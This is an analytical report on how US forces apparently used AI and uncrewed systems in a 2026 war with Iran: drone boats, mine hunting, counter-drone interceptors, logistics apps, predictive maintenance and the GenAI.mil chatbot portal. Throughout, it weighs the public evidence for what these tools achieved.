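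Tim Hawkins, the Central Command spokesman, said that the GARC had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles, which are among the few specific figures the military has published for any uncrewed system in the war. The war was then 26 days old, or 624 hours, so on average less than one boat was at sea at a time. The boats averaged about five knots, which suggests that they spent much of their time loitering.

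Hours and miles don't show what the patrols achieved. Hawkins did not say how many boats took part, what they detected or whether anyone acted on it. Jeans found no sign that the United States had used uncrewed boats to attack anything. Militarnyi's *US Deploys GARC Naval Drones in Middle East* lists missile guidance among the boats' tasks, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys GARC Drone Boats for First Combat Patrols Against Iran* places the patrols in the Strait of Hormuz. Neither detail is in Hawkins' statement.

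Task Force 59, a Navy unit in Bahrain, specializes in bringing autonomous craft and AI into naval operations, according to SOF News' *Navy Deploys GARC Sea Drone for Autonomous ISR Operations*. It belongs to the Fifth Fleet, which operates the GARC among other surface drones. Before the war, the task force had tested several types, including wind-driven boats that can stay at sea for months. Hawkins declined to name the other uncrewed systems in use, so the GARC was the only uncrewed boat confirmed to have taken part in the campaign in March.

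### Steering, collisions and recognition

BlackSea declined to comment to Jeans, and Hawkins did not describe the GARC's software. Uncrewed patrol boats generally use satellite navigation to follow a list of positions, like a drone on a fixed route, but they also have to avoid other vessels. Radar and cameras find those nearby, and software works out whether any of them is on a collision course.

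Suppose the patrol boat is heading north at ten knots, and a wooden cargo boat is approaching from the east at the same speed. Each is one nautical mile from the point where their paths cross, so they would collide in six minutes. The software detects that the cargo boat is getting closer while its direction from the patrol boat stays the same. Under the international rules for avoiding collisions, a vessel must give way to one crossing from its right, so the patrol boat turns right and passes behind the cargo boat.

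All of this requires only geometry and a set of rules, so an ordinary program can do it if the sensors are accurate. Recognizing the other vessel is harder and requires computer vision. A fishing boat and a small minelayer can look alike on radar. A camera might show mines on the deck, but from two metres above the water the horizon is only about 2.7 nautical miles away, and spray and glare hide details. If the software mislabels the boat, it may waste a sailor's time or let a minelayer pass. How the GARC divides this work between software and sailors ashore is not public.

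### Breakdowns and the official reply

The GARC had problems before and during the war. In 2025 Reuters reported several performance and safety failures, including a military test in which one boat hit another vessel at speed. In March 2026 a source briefed on the matter told Jeans that another GARC had recently stopped working during a failed test in the Middle East. The Navy's wider program for uncrewed vessels was behind schedule and had run into technical problems and concerns about cost.

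Hawkins declined to comment on the failed tests but called the GARC "an emerging capability" that helps the fleet know what is happening in regional waters. His description implies that the boat is immature, but it does not address whether the boat is safe to run near other ships.

One boat's failure in a test is weak evidence about the wartime patrols, especially when the account comes from one unnamed source. The 450 hours are not strong evidence of reliability either. If ten boats shared those hours, they averaged less than two days each, and a fault that appears once in 100 hours could have stopped four or five of them. To judge reliability, outsiders would need the number of boats, the number of breakdowns and how often a sailor had to take over the steering.

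### Hunting mines in the Strait of Hormuz

On 11 April, during the ceasefire, two American destroyers passed through the strait to start clearing Iranian mines. Underwater drones would join them within days, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The destroyers are not specialized mine-clearing ships, so the drones and other forces would have to do most of the searching.

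Central Command did not name the drones. DefenseScoop suggested that the Navy could use the Knifefish, a torpedo-shaped vehicle from General Dynamics. A repost of a news report, *U.S. Navy Deploys Sea Robots To Sweep Hormuz Chokepoint For Mines*, also names the smaller MK18 Mod 2 Kingfish. On 19 April an unnamed defence official told the *Wall Street Journal* that crewed and uncrewed systems were in use, according to the blog Awesome Capital's *US deploys drones in Hormuz mine clearance* (2026). Uncrewed systems therefore probably took part in the clearance, but the models are unconfirmed. The clearance began during a ceasefire, so this was not combat use.

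An underwater drone cannot receive satellite navigation signals while submerged, so it estimates its position from its speed and heading. The error grows until the drone surfaces and gets a satellite fix. The drone moves back and forth in parallel lines while its sonar sends out sound and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes.

The search is slow because a drone that moves at four knots and scans a strip 100 metres wide covers about 0.74 square kilometres an hour. Without allowing for overlaps, turns or battery changes, one drone would take about 68 hours to search a shipping lane one kilometre wide and 50 kilometres long, and ten drones would take about seven.

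AI can help analyze the pictures once they come back. Software marks mine-shaped objects, a specialist examines them, and another vehicle or a diver takes a closer look before anyone destroys an object. If ten of 1,000 objects on the seabed are mines, a program that catches 90 percent of the mines and wrongly flags 10 percent of everything else will mark nine mines and 99 rocks, oil drums and anchors. The specialist then has 108 objects to check instead of 1,000, but the program has missed one mine, which remains in the shipping lane.

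The argument for sending uncrewed systems into minefields is the same as for using the Reaper. Scott Savitz, an engineer at the research organization RAND who used to work with the Navy's mine warfare command, said that losing some drones in a minefield is "much more palatable" because the Navy can replace them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in April that wargames showed uncrewed systems could clear the strait within weeks (Dee, 2026, *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz*).

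Clark's estimate assumed that nobody would interfere. Within days of the start, Iran closed the waterway again and two of its gunboats fired on a tanker near Oman. US forces were still attacking Iranian minelayers on 30 August. The drones have to search the lane again after every new report of minelaying.

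## Defence against Iranian drones and missiles

By the fourth day of the war, Iran had answered the American and Israeli strikes with more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. US forces and their partners shot down most of them, mainly with weapons and software designed before modern AI. Newer AI tools seem to have played a small part. The best-documented one is an interceptor drone called Merops, which US troops reportedly first used to destroy an Iranian drone in July.

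### From detection to interception

Software helps at nearly every step of shooting down a Shahed, the slow Iranian drone that SpektreWorks copied to make LUCAS. Some of this software uses machine learning, which means it learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote.

| Step | What happens | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radars, cameras or radio receivers pick up an object | Conventional signal processing for radar and radio, machine learning for camera images |
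| Track | Software merges the sensors' reports into one path | Statistical formulas that date from the 1960s |
| Classify | Software judges whether the object is a drone, a bird or a friendly aircraft | Fixed rules about speed, height and identification signals, or machine learning |
| Propose | Software works out which weapons can reach the drone in time | Geometry and a list of priorities |
| Approve | An officer orders the shot | Human judgement, except in automatic modes |
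| Guide | The interceptor steers towards the drone | Radar or a heat sensor, with machine learning in some newer interceptors |

Machine learning helps most with classification. A small drone and a large bird can look alike on radar, but a program trained on thousands of recorded echoes can learn to tell a spinning propeller from flapping wings.

Tracking is an older problem. If two radars report objects 200 metres apart, the software has to determine whether they have detected one drone or two. The base may waste an interceptor if the software counts one drone as two, or leave a drone unopposed if it counts two as one.

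### Automatic modes in Patriot and Aegis

Two of the main American defences could fire automatically long before the current wave of AI. Patriot is an Army missile system that entered service in the 1980s, and Aegis is the combat system on Navy destroyers and cruisers. Both have modes in which they engage any object that meets preset conditions unless the crew stops them, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

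The conditions are fixed rules. Patriot, for example, measures an object's speed and path and calculates where it will land. If the object is falling like a ballistic missile towards an area that the battery protects, the system can launch an interceptor. The system does this using physics and a few thresholds, without machine learning.

A system that follows fixed rules can still misidentify a target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both airmen. There is no public information on how often American crews used the automatic modes against Iran.

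### Seconds to approve a shot

Staff planning to bomb a building can usually put off the decision for a day with little consequence, but if a crew defending a base delays by a few minutes, the result is the same as if it had decided not to fire.

A Shahed flies at about 185 km/h. If a base's crew detects ten of them 10 km away and wants to hit them all at least 2 km out, it has about 156 seconds, the time the drones take to fly 8 km. If an interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach its target, the crew has 96 seconds to identify ten drones and approve ten shots, or less than ten seconds for each. A ballistic missile that falls at 2 km a second covers the last 40 km in 20 seconds, though satellites may have detected its launch several minutes earlier.

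Commanders can save time by making part of the decision to fire in advance. An officer might approve shots at anything that comes from the north, flies below a certain height and sends no friendly identification signal. The officer uses judgement when setting the rule, and the crew then watches for exceptions.

A mistaken interception usually does less harm than a mistaken strike, because most objects flying at a base under attack have nobody aboard. But it can bring down friendly aircraft, even under human control, as when a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15Es.

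### Lattice

Lattice, from the American defence company Anduril, shows reports from many sensors on one screen and connects them to weapons. It uses computer vision and other AI to detect, track and classify drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Army Enterprise Contract with Anduril Positions Lattice as Core Platform*. NextGen Defense reports that the Army wants such software to let one operator engage several threats at once.

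There is little evidence that US forces used Lattice against Iran. Patricia Brennan writes in an analysis for The Washington Institute that Lattice "integrated sensor data to support situational awareness and autonomous operations". As an Air Force officer, Brennan may have first-hand knowledge, but she cites no source and doesn't name a base, a unit or an interception.

Other facts make it plausible that US forces used Lattice in the war. Central Command had tried it in an exercise called Desert Guardian, in which more than ten teams connected their sensors to it (Unmanned Airspace, *Sensor integration efforts demonstrated at CENTCOM C-UAS exercise*). Four months before the war, Anduril won an Army competition for software to direct counter-drone weapons (Ames 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The Pentagon's counter-drone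 task force has also chosen Lattice under an $87 million contract, according to a September report (Vincent 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).

Troops at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia tracked threats with Forward Area Air Defense, a command system that the Army first fielded in the 1990s, according to a Reuters report in the Arizona Daily Star. The report, which is the most detailed account of the defences at one American base, does not mention Lattice. Other bases may have used Lattice, but no named official appears to have confirmed it.

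### Merops interceptor drones

Merops consists of a launcher, a ground station and a small propeller-driven drone, the Surveyor, that destroys other drones by ramming them or exploding nearby. Project Eagle, a company backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, developed Merops. The Surveyor flies at more than 280 km/h and can follow a target using radio signals, heat or radar, according to UNITED24 Media.

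The AI matters most when jamming cuts the link between the interceptor and its operator. A remotely piloted drone would then lose its target, but the Surveyor's onboard software can keep the target in view and steer towards it. The operator can also fly the Surveyor by hand with an Xbox controller.

The Army has confirmed that it sent Merops to the Middle East. A defence official told Rozouvan (*US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*) that more than 20 systems were there and were operational within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes. The military added radars, which the official called "particularly helpful when there are multiple projectiles in the air".

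Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in April that the Army had bought 13,000 of the interceptors within about eight days of the start of the war. *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026) notes that Driscoll praised them but did not say how many Shaheds they had shot down. The testimony it reports therefore does not fully support the article's headline or its statement that the drones had helped save American lives.

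In late July, Business Insider reported that US troops in Kuwait had destroyed at least one Shahed with Merops that week. This was the first time US forces had used the system in combat, according to InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026), which summarizes the report and cites an unnamed source for the interception. If that is right, US forces shot down nothing with Merops during the 38 days of heavy bombing. Earlier successes may have gone unreported, but the Army had good reason to publicize them.

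Merops has a much longer record in Ukraine, where several outlets credit it with downing more than 1,000 Shaheds, though public video is scarce. In June, a Ukrainian unit posted video of an interception without identifying the interceptor. The military analyst Rob Lee called it the first public video he believed showed Merops attacking a Shahed-type drone, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Ukrainian results may also not carry over to new crews in the Gulf. Two people told Reuters that a Merops interceptor went out of control during a test at Prince Sultan in April and crashed into a toilet block.

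The Army was still satisfied enough with Merops to make it a program of record, which took 142 days, according to Newdick (2026) in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*.

Prince Sultan's main interceptor against short-range drone attacks was the Coyote, made by RTX. An RTX spokesman told Reuters that it had defeated "hundreds of aerial threats during combat operations", but did not say how many of those were Iranian drones in this war or credit AI with the results.

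### Ukrainian software and specialists

After nearly three years of shooting down Russian Shaheds, Ukraine offered to strengthen American defences with large numbers of interceptor drones. The United States declined in August 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*.

On 5 March 2026, five days after Iran's first counter-strikes, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the United States had asked Ukraine for help. The same day, President Trump told Reuters that he would take "any assistance from any country" (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026). The next day he told Fox News that the United States did not need Ukraine's help with drone defence. By mid-March Ukraine had about 200 specialists in the region, and some reportedly worked with Americans to protect bases in Jordan.

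Reuters also reported in April, citing five people with knowledge of the matter, that the US military had introduced a Ukrainian product called Sky Map at Prince Sultan and that Ukrainian officers had trained American troops to use it. Sky Map combines data from radars and other sensors, displays incoming drones on a map and helps crews send interceptors after them. Its maker, Sky Fortress, began by placing more than 10,000 microphones across Ukraine, a cheap way to detect drones that have loud piston engines and fly too low for distant radars. It is unclear whether the company brought microphones to Saudi Arabia.

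Central Command declined to comment on Sky Map. Five sources make its delivery likely, but Reuters did not report any interception with it or describe any AI in it. Much of what Sky Map does is data fusion, which can work without machine learning. The experience of the Ukrainians who came with it may have been its most valuable contribution.

### The price of an interception

Driscoll argued for Merops mainly on cost. Each interceptor costs about $15,000, and he put the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000. Even if only half of the interceptors hit, stopping a drone costs about $30,000 on average, which is no more than the attacker spends.

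Other weapons used against drones are more expensive. The prices in the table below come from Altman's article and Altman and Trevithick's *Dozens of VAMPIRE Counter-Drone Laser Rocket Systems Heading To Mideast* (2026). The 50 percent hit rate is invented for comparison, because the military has not published the real rates.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Cost per drone if half the shots hit |
|---|---|---|
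| Merops interceptor | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| APKWS laser-guided rocket | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| Coyote interceptor | about $150,000 | $300,000 |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1 million | $2 million |

A defender can rationally spend more than the attacker if the drone would otherwise hit something valuable. For example, a $1 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $16 million Reaper on the ground. The price difference matters more over months, when the side with the more expensive weapons may run out first.

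Merops does little to relieve the worst shortage, that of interceptors for ballistic missiles. US forces generally don't fire Patriots at drones, according to CSIS, so a $15,000 Merops drone can seldom replace a Patriot. The United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at high altitude, to defend Israel alone, according to Pentagon assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). By late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, according to a CSIS estimate quoted in Stars and Stripes (2026). CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping ballistic missiles.

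### What was stopped and what got through

The published interception rates are high, but most come from America's partners:

- The United Arab Emirates reported that defenders had intercepted 1,110 of 1,184 drones (94 percent) and 190 of 205 ballistic missiles (93 percent) in the first week, according to The National (2026).
- Israel's defences stopped almost 90 percent of 650 medium-range missiles, according to a *Times of Israel* count cited by Breaking Defense (2026).
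- Across the region, American, Israeli and Arab defences intercepted over 90 percent of missiles and drones, according to JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026), a report from a Washington research group that favours close US-Israeli military ties.

Central Command does not appear to have published an interception rate for US bases. CSIS could not tell whether the Gulf states' figures included American interceptions, but thought they probably did.

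Defenders stopped 94 percent of the drones, but 74 still fell inside the Emirates in a week, compared with only two ballistic missiles. The other 13 missiles that defenders did not destroy fell into the sea. JINSA found that drones made more than twice as many hits as missiles across the region.

The deadliest failure for US forces came on 1 March, when an Iranian drone hit a tactical operations centre at Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Americans. Gen. Caine confirmed the next day that a weapon had got past layered air defences, DefenseScoop reported. The site reportedly had too little counter-drone and early-warning equipment, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*. The centre also had little overhead protection, and better software would not have made up for either weakness.

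The *Washington Post* later counted at least 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites. Its analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), drew mainly on satellite images that Iranian media had published. Reporters confirmed 109 of the images against European and commercial ones, left out 19 that they could not confirm, and found no sign of manipulation.

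The count is probably too low, because it covers only the period up to 14 April and depends on the images available. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive or that it showed defences had failed, but gave no specifics. The count can't be used to calculate an interception rate, because one missile can damage several buildings and some of the damage may have occurred after troops had left.

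Iran also hit the defences, including Patriot equipment in Bahrain and Kuwait and THAAD radars or related equipment in Jordan and the Emirates. Each lost radar makes a program that merges sensor reports less useful.

An unnamed US official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that Iran attacked at least nine US outposts in less than three weeks in July and overwhelmed some defences with a mixture of drones and advanced missiles. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *New York Times*, reported that some of the missiles could change course suddenly. This makes them harder to stop because the defenders' software has to predict where a missile will be when the interceptor arrives. A strike on a housing unit in Jordan on 17 July killed three soldiers.

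The attacks continued into the winter. According to Altman and Trevithick, an American official said in early December that US forces were intercepting about a dozen Iranian drones a day over the Strait of Hormuz. In the second half of November, drones and missiles still hit at least 15 commercial ships trying to leave under American protection.

### Why the interception rate is weak evidence about AI

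The dates rule out giving Merops much of the credit for stopping Iranian drones. The Emirates reported stopping more than 90 percent of drones by 7 March, when Merops systems had just begun to reach the region. The first reported American interception with one came four months later.

JINSA attributes the high rates mostly to factors other than AI. Before the war, the United States sent extra THAAD and Patriot batteries, carrier groups and 200 fighters. More than a dozen partners shared warnings and radar data. American and Israeli aircraft also bombed the launchers. Israel's military reported that 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the 16th day, and missile defences usually do better when fewer missiles arrive at once. Maven may have helped find some of those launchers, but that would be a benefit of AI in attack rather than in defence.

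The interception rate also depends on what the defenders try to hit. Suppose Iran fires 100 drones, 20 of them heading for empty desert, and the defenders ignore those and destroy 72 of the other 80. They have stopped 72 percent of all the drones but 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The official who spoke to Turse said that US forces were letting some missiles through when no American lives were at risk, to save interceptors. Software that predicts impact points well could make that choice safer and save hundreds of interceptors, even if the overall rate fell.

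As with the tool that sent threat warnings to aircrews, measuring what AI added would require comparing similar cases with and without it. For base defence, this means comparing bases under similar attacks, including how many interceptors each one fired. Central Command may have the records to do this, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

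## Supply, maintenance and office work

Much of the US military's AI does routine work such as moving supplies, predicting repairs and handling paperwork. Scott Bade of Eurasia Group considers these uses far more typical than autonomous weapons, and told GZERO Media that "the Pentagon is a giant office building". Kahn also listed logistics and maintenance in her NPR interview. Only the tools of US Transportation Command, the headquarters that moves troops and cargo, have a clear public link to the war with Iran. The Air Force's maintenance software probably covered some of the aircraft that flew in the war. Staff across the Pentagon were using its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, during the war, but no official appears to have linked it to the campaign.

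### Transportation Command's wartime apps

When the war began, Transportation Command moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its global operations centre for the first time. They had worked in a different building and received requests by email. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described the change in an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Operations staff brought a problem to the specialists, who had 24 hours to build a first working version of an app and then improved it. They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

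All the apps ran inside Maven, but they used its data on flights and cargo rather than its targeting tools. Samuelson described two of them:

- **Diplomatic cables:** The command's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of messages from the State Department. An AI tool searched them and summarized those likely to affect transport, such as a country's refusal to let American aircraft use its bases or airspace.
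- **Morning summary:** A bot went through 24 hours of data on aircraft and cargo. When the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, asked what had happened overnight, it produced a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. A team of four or five people used to take hours to do this.

If the team needed three hours, the bot saved 12 to 15 hours of staff time a day. But counting late flights takes only an ordinary database query, while a language model is better suited to the cables. Samuelson did not say what kind of AI either tool used.

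His account is good evidence that the command used AI in the war. The number of apps is less informative because it includes simple dashboards and only some of the prototypes are still in use.

A faster summary also does not show that cargo arrived sooner. The bot reported daily figures on late movements, so the command must have them, but it does not appear to have published any.

Some of the benefit may have come from where the engineers sat, since an engineer who can see the operations screens and talk to the person with the problem will probably build a better tool, with or without AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former Navy intelligence officer, argues more generally that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them".

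Reed had been vaguer than Samuelson when he spoke to reporters on 22 April, saying that "some 'smart' systems" had helped the command keep track of events and develop options faster. The command had sent aircraft through alternative airfields and ports and spread its fuel over more storage sites, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Reed did not credit AI with any specific route change and gave no delivery times.

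### Sending supplies before anyone asks

In most military supply systems, a unit that runs low on something orders more. Reed wants to replace this "pull" system with a "push" system, in which planners forecast what the unit will need and send it before the unit asks. Sending supplies early matters most for heavy cargo that travels by sea, because a ship may take weeks to reach the Gulf.

*Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate on 12 March, lists AI models that help his command manage bulk fuel, prepare budgets and predict demand for transport. The war was then 12 days old, but the testimony does not connect any of these models with it. The command's new transport management system cannot have helped, because it is not due to be fully available until the 2030 fiscal year.

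In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the war had revealed a need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The arithmetic is simple. A force with 300 interceptors that fires five a day and receives one a day will run out in 75 days. Getting current counts from every base, ship and depot is harder, as is guessing how many missiles Iran will fire next month.

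Stanley's remark suggests that US forces lacked a good tool for this in the spring, when they were using up much of their stock of Patriot interceptors. He was also describing Maven's spread into logistics, readiness and budget data, so he had an interest in presenting the gap as one Maven could fill.

### How predictive maintenance works

Mechanics can replace a part when it breaks or after a fixed number of flying hours. Predictive maintenance is a third method, which uses data from each aircraft to estimate when its own parts will fail:

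1. Sensors record, for example, the pressure, temperature and vibration of a fuel pump during each flight.
2. Software combines the readings with repair records, such as the pump's age and how earlier pumps failed.
3. A model that has learned from past failures estimates the chance that the pump will fail soon.
4. A mechanic or engineer checks the warning.
5. A planner schedules a replacement or sends a spare to the aircraft's base.

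Machine learning does its work in the third step. The rest is sensors, record-keeping and human judgement.

In an example with invented numbers, fifty aircraft are spread evenly over five bases, and each has a 4 percent chance that its fuel pump fails this week. The planner should expect two failures (50 × 0.04) but does not know where they will happen. If the planner sends one spare to each base, on average more than three will go unused, and there is still about a one in four chance that some base needs a second pump.

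A better forecast might show that four of the aircraft each have a 45 percent chance of a pump failure, while the other 46 each have a chance of about 0.4 percent. The expected total is still two failures, but the four high-risk aircraft account for 1.8 of it. If three of them are at one base and the fourth is at another, the planner sends three pumps to the first base, one to the second and none to the others. Mechanics replace the four pumps before the aircraft fly again.

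This prevents 90 percent of the expected failures with four spares instead of five. On average, though, about two of the four old pumps would have lasted the week. Replacing them early is worthwhile if a pump is cheap compared with a cancelled mission, but less so if pumps are scarce.

### The Air Force's maintenance software

The Air Force's official system for this work is PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant), which it developed with the company C3 AI. Engineers use PANDA's warnings to decide which parts to replace first, and supply analysts use its forecasts to decide which to stock, according to C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI*.

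When PANDA received its official status in 2023, it covered 16 groups of aircraft and routinely produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. That figure combines predictions with sensor alerts, which may not require AI, since a simple program can send an alert whenever a temperature passes a fixed limit. The figure does not measure how many warnings were right.

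The office that runs PANDA says its work saves thousands of maintenance hours a year (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *PANDA*). That is little for a large air force, since even 9,000 hours is only about what five full-time mechanics work in a year. The larger benefit, if there is one, would be more aircraft ready to fly, but the page gives no figure for that.

Air Force officials were still cautious about AI for maintenance and supply in July. They told reporters that most of the service's projects were experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). "We definitely have our foot in the pool," said Brig. Gen. William Ottati, who oversees the buying of transport and refuelling aircraft.

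The Air Force's limited use of AI maintenance tools makes it less likely that they played a large role in the spring campaign. The Air Force was using one predictive tool for the engines of T-38 training jets and C-130 transport aircraft, but had not yet extended it to the F100, which powers the F-15E fighters that flew against Iran. It was still experimenting with a tool to identify the parts most likely to ground an F-16, and it planned to add AI-enabled maintenance to the B-52 bomber within a year.

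PANDA probably covered some of the aircraft in the war, because all nine of the Air Force's major commands used it. But neither the Air Force nor Central Command appears to have said that PANDA kept a particular squadron flying, or to have published readiness rates for the aircraft in the campaign.

The Army has a different kind of maintenance tool, an AI assistant called AIAM that gives soldiers expert help with repairs at any hour, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC civilian supports Soldiers through smarter tech solutions*. It too has no public link to the Iran war.

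### GenAI.mil and other office tools

GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's military and civilian staff, about three million people, access to commercial chatbots. It launched so abruptly on 9 December 2025 that one Army office wondered whether the pop-up announcing it was a cyberattack. At first the portal offered only a version of Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, almost five months after the heavy bombing ended.

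Use of the portal grew quickly during the war, to more than 1.2 million users by 23 April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and 1.5 million by June. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* is almost certainly wrong to describe the 1.5 million as daily users. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

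Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported an even higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's total may have been out of date, because the Pentagon had already reported the same number in August.

User counts show that people find the portal convenient or that their superiors expect them to use it, but not how much time it saves. In December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to make AI part of their work "every single day".

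Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Fortune (2026), which quotes him, notes that Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If each took 195 fewer hours, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 full-time employees in a workforce of three million. Michael gave his figures as an example, not as the result of a study, and did not say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

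GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, some of it sensitive, so staff were not supposed to use it for secret war plans. They may well have used it to draft a trucking contract in Kuwait or a request for more mechanics. But nobody appears to have published an example from the Iran campaign, and the available figures cover the whole Pentagon.

The Defense Logistics Agency buys fuel, food and spare parts for US forces. By September it had nearly 200 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). Some of the agency's supplies went to the Gulf, but it is not known whether the agents had anything to do with them.

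### Why success is hard to see

These tools could still matter a great deal. Suppose 200 aircraft are in the region and better repair forecasts raise the share ready to fly on an average day from 70 to 75 percent. Commanders would then have ten more aircraft available without buying any. The gain would be especially useful in transport and refuelling, where senators warned in March that the war was adding to the strain on an ageing fleet, DefenseScoop reported.

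A breakdown that does not happen cannot be filmed or counted. Readiness also depends on how many mechanics and spare parts a squadron has and how hard it flies its aircraft. In wartime the military has good reason to keep readiness figures secret, since Iran could learn from them how many aircraft could take off.

Predictive maintenance would be easier to test than most military AI. Engineers could take the pumps that mechanics replaced early, run them on a test bench and see how many were about to fail. They could also count the failures that came without a warning. The results would reveal nothing about operations, so the Air Force could publish them without helping Iran.

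### Bad data and wrong forecasts

A forecast can be wrong even if the model works as its designers intended. For example, a model trained mainly on data from flights in cool weather might misclassify the effects of Gulf heat as signs of wear. If it flagged 30 aircraft instead of four, and each inspection took four hours, mechanics would spend 120 hours looking for mostly nonexistent faults. A cautious commander might ground all 30 aircraft until the inspections were finished. A model will also probably miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training data, and mechanics who trust the model may stop looking for it.

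Errors in stock records can send munitions to the wrong base. Suppose crews at one base fire 45 of their 60 interceptors overnight and nobody updates the database. The software sends the next shipment to another base that appears to have fewer interceptors. If the shipment goes by sea, correcting the mistake could take weeks. An experienced supply officer who had heard about the overnight attack might have caught the error.

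An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose. In September Reed warned that adversaries might manipulate algorithms and lead logistics staff into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). He also said the command's own problems included scarce data and flawed synthetic data, which programmers generate to fill gaps in real records. He did not say that any of this had happened in the war.

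Officials disagree about how good the data must be before anyone relies on it. Ottati wants companies to show where their tools get their information, because "if you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers". The chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency said in February that staff already make decisions with imperfect data and should not wait for perfect data before using AI. His advice is reasonable for fuel pumps, since the next cargo flight can usually correct a mistake, but riskier for interceptors, because a base that runs out may be attacked before the next shipment arrives.

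## Whether faster operations changed the course of the war

Adm. Cooper made his broadest claim for AI in his video briefing of 11 March, the 12th day of the war. He said advanced AI tools could turn processes that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026). The claim often appears with two totals, as in Patricia Brennan's analysis for The Washington Institute: US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

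The argument is that AI made the campaign faster and that the faster campaign brought the United States closer to winning. Cooper did not say which processes had shrunk to seconds. Users said that threat warnings for aircrews and Transportation Command's morning summary had been cut to seconds, but neither tool carries out strikes.

### What limits the number of strikes

The number of targets a force can hit in a day is limited by both how many its staff can prepare and how many its aircraft, ships and missiles can reach. If the staff can prepare 300 and the weapons can reach 400, a tool that doubles the staff's output lets the force hit 100 more. If the staff can already prepare 500, the same tool adds none.

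In the opening days, planners probably had more targets than they needed, since they were working mostly from prewar lists. Officials had added hundreds of locations to those lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites the *Washington Post*. The *Post* also reported that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking. That may have saved planners a lot of work, but they could do much of it before the war began.

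US forces were unusually well armed. The Washington Examiner lists stealth fighters, three types of heavy bomber and several older jets among the aircraft used in the first 100 hours. Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, and its aircraft made American flights safer by destroying air-defence batteries.

The pace also fell as the war went on. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Project Maven, recalled in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that US forces had hit about 6,000 targets within ten days, or about 600 a day. The other 7,000 or so took four weeks, at about 250 a day. The pace probably fell because the easy targets were gone and fewer aircraft and missiles were available each day, not because the software had become slower.

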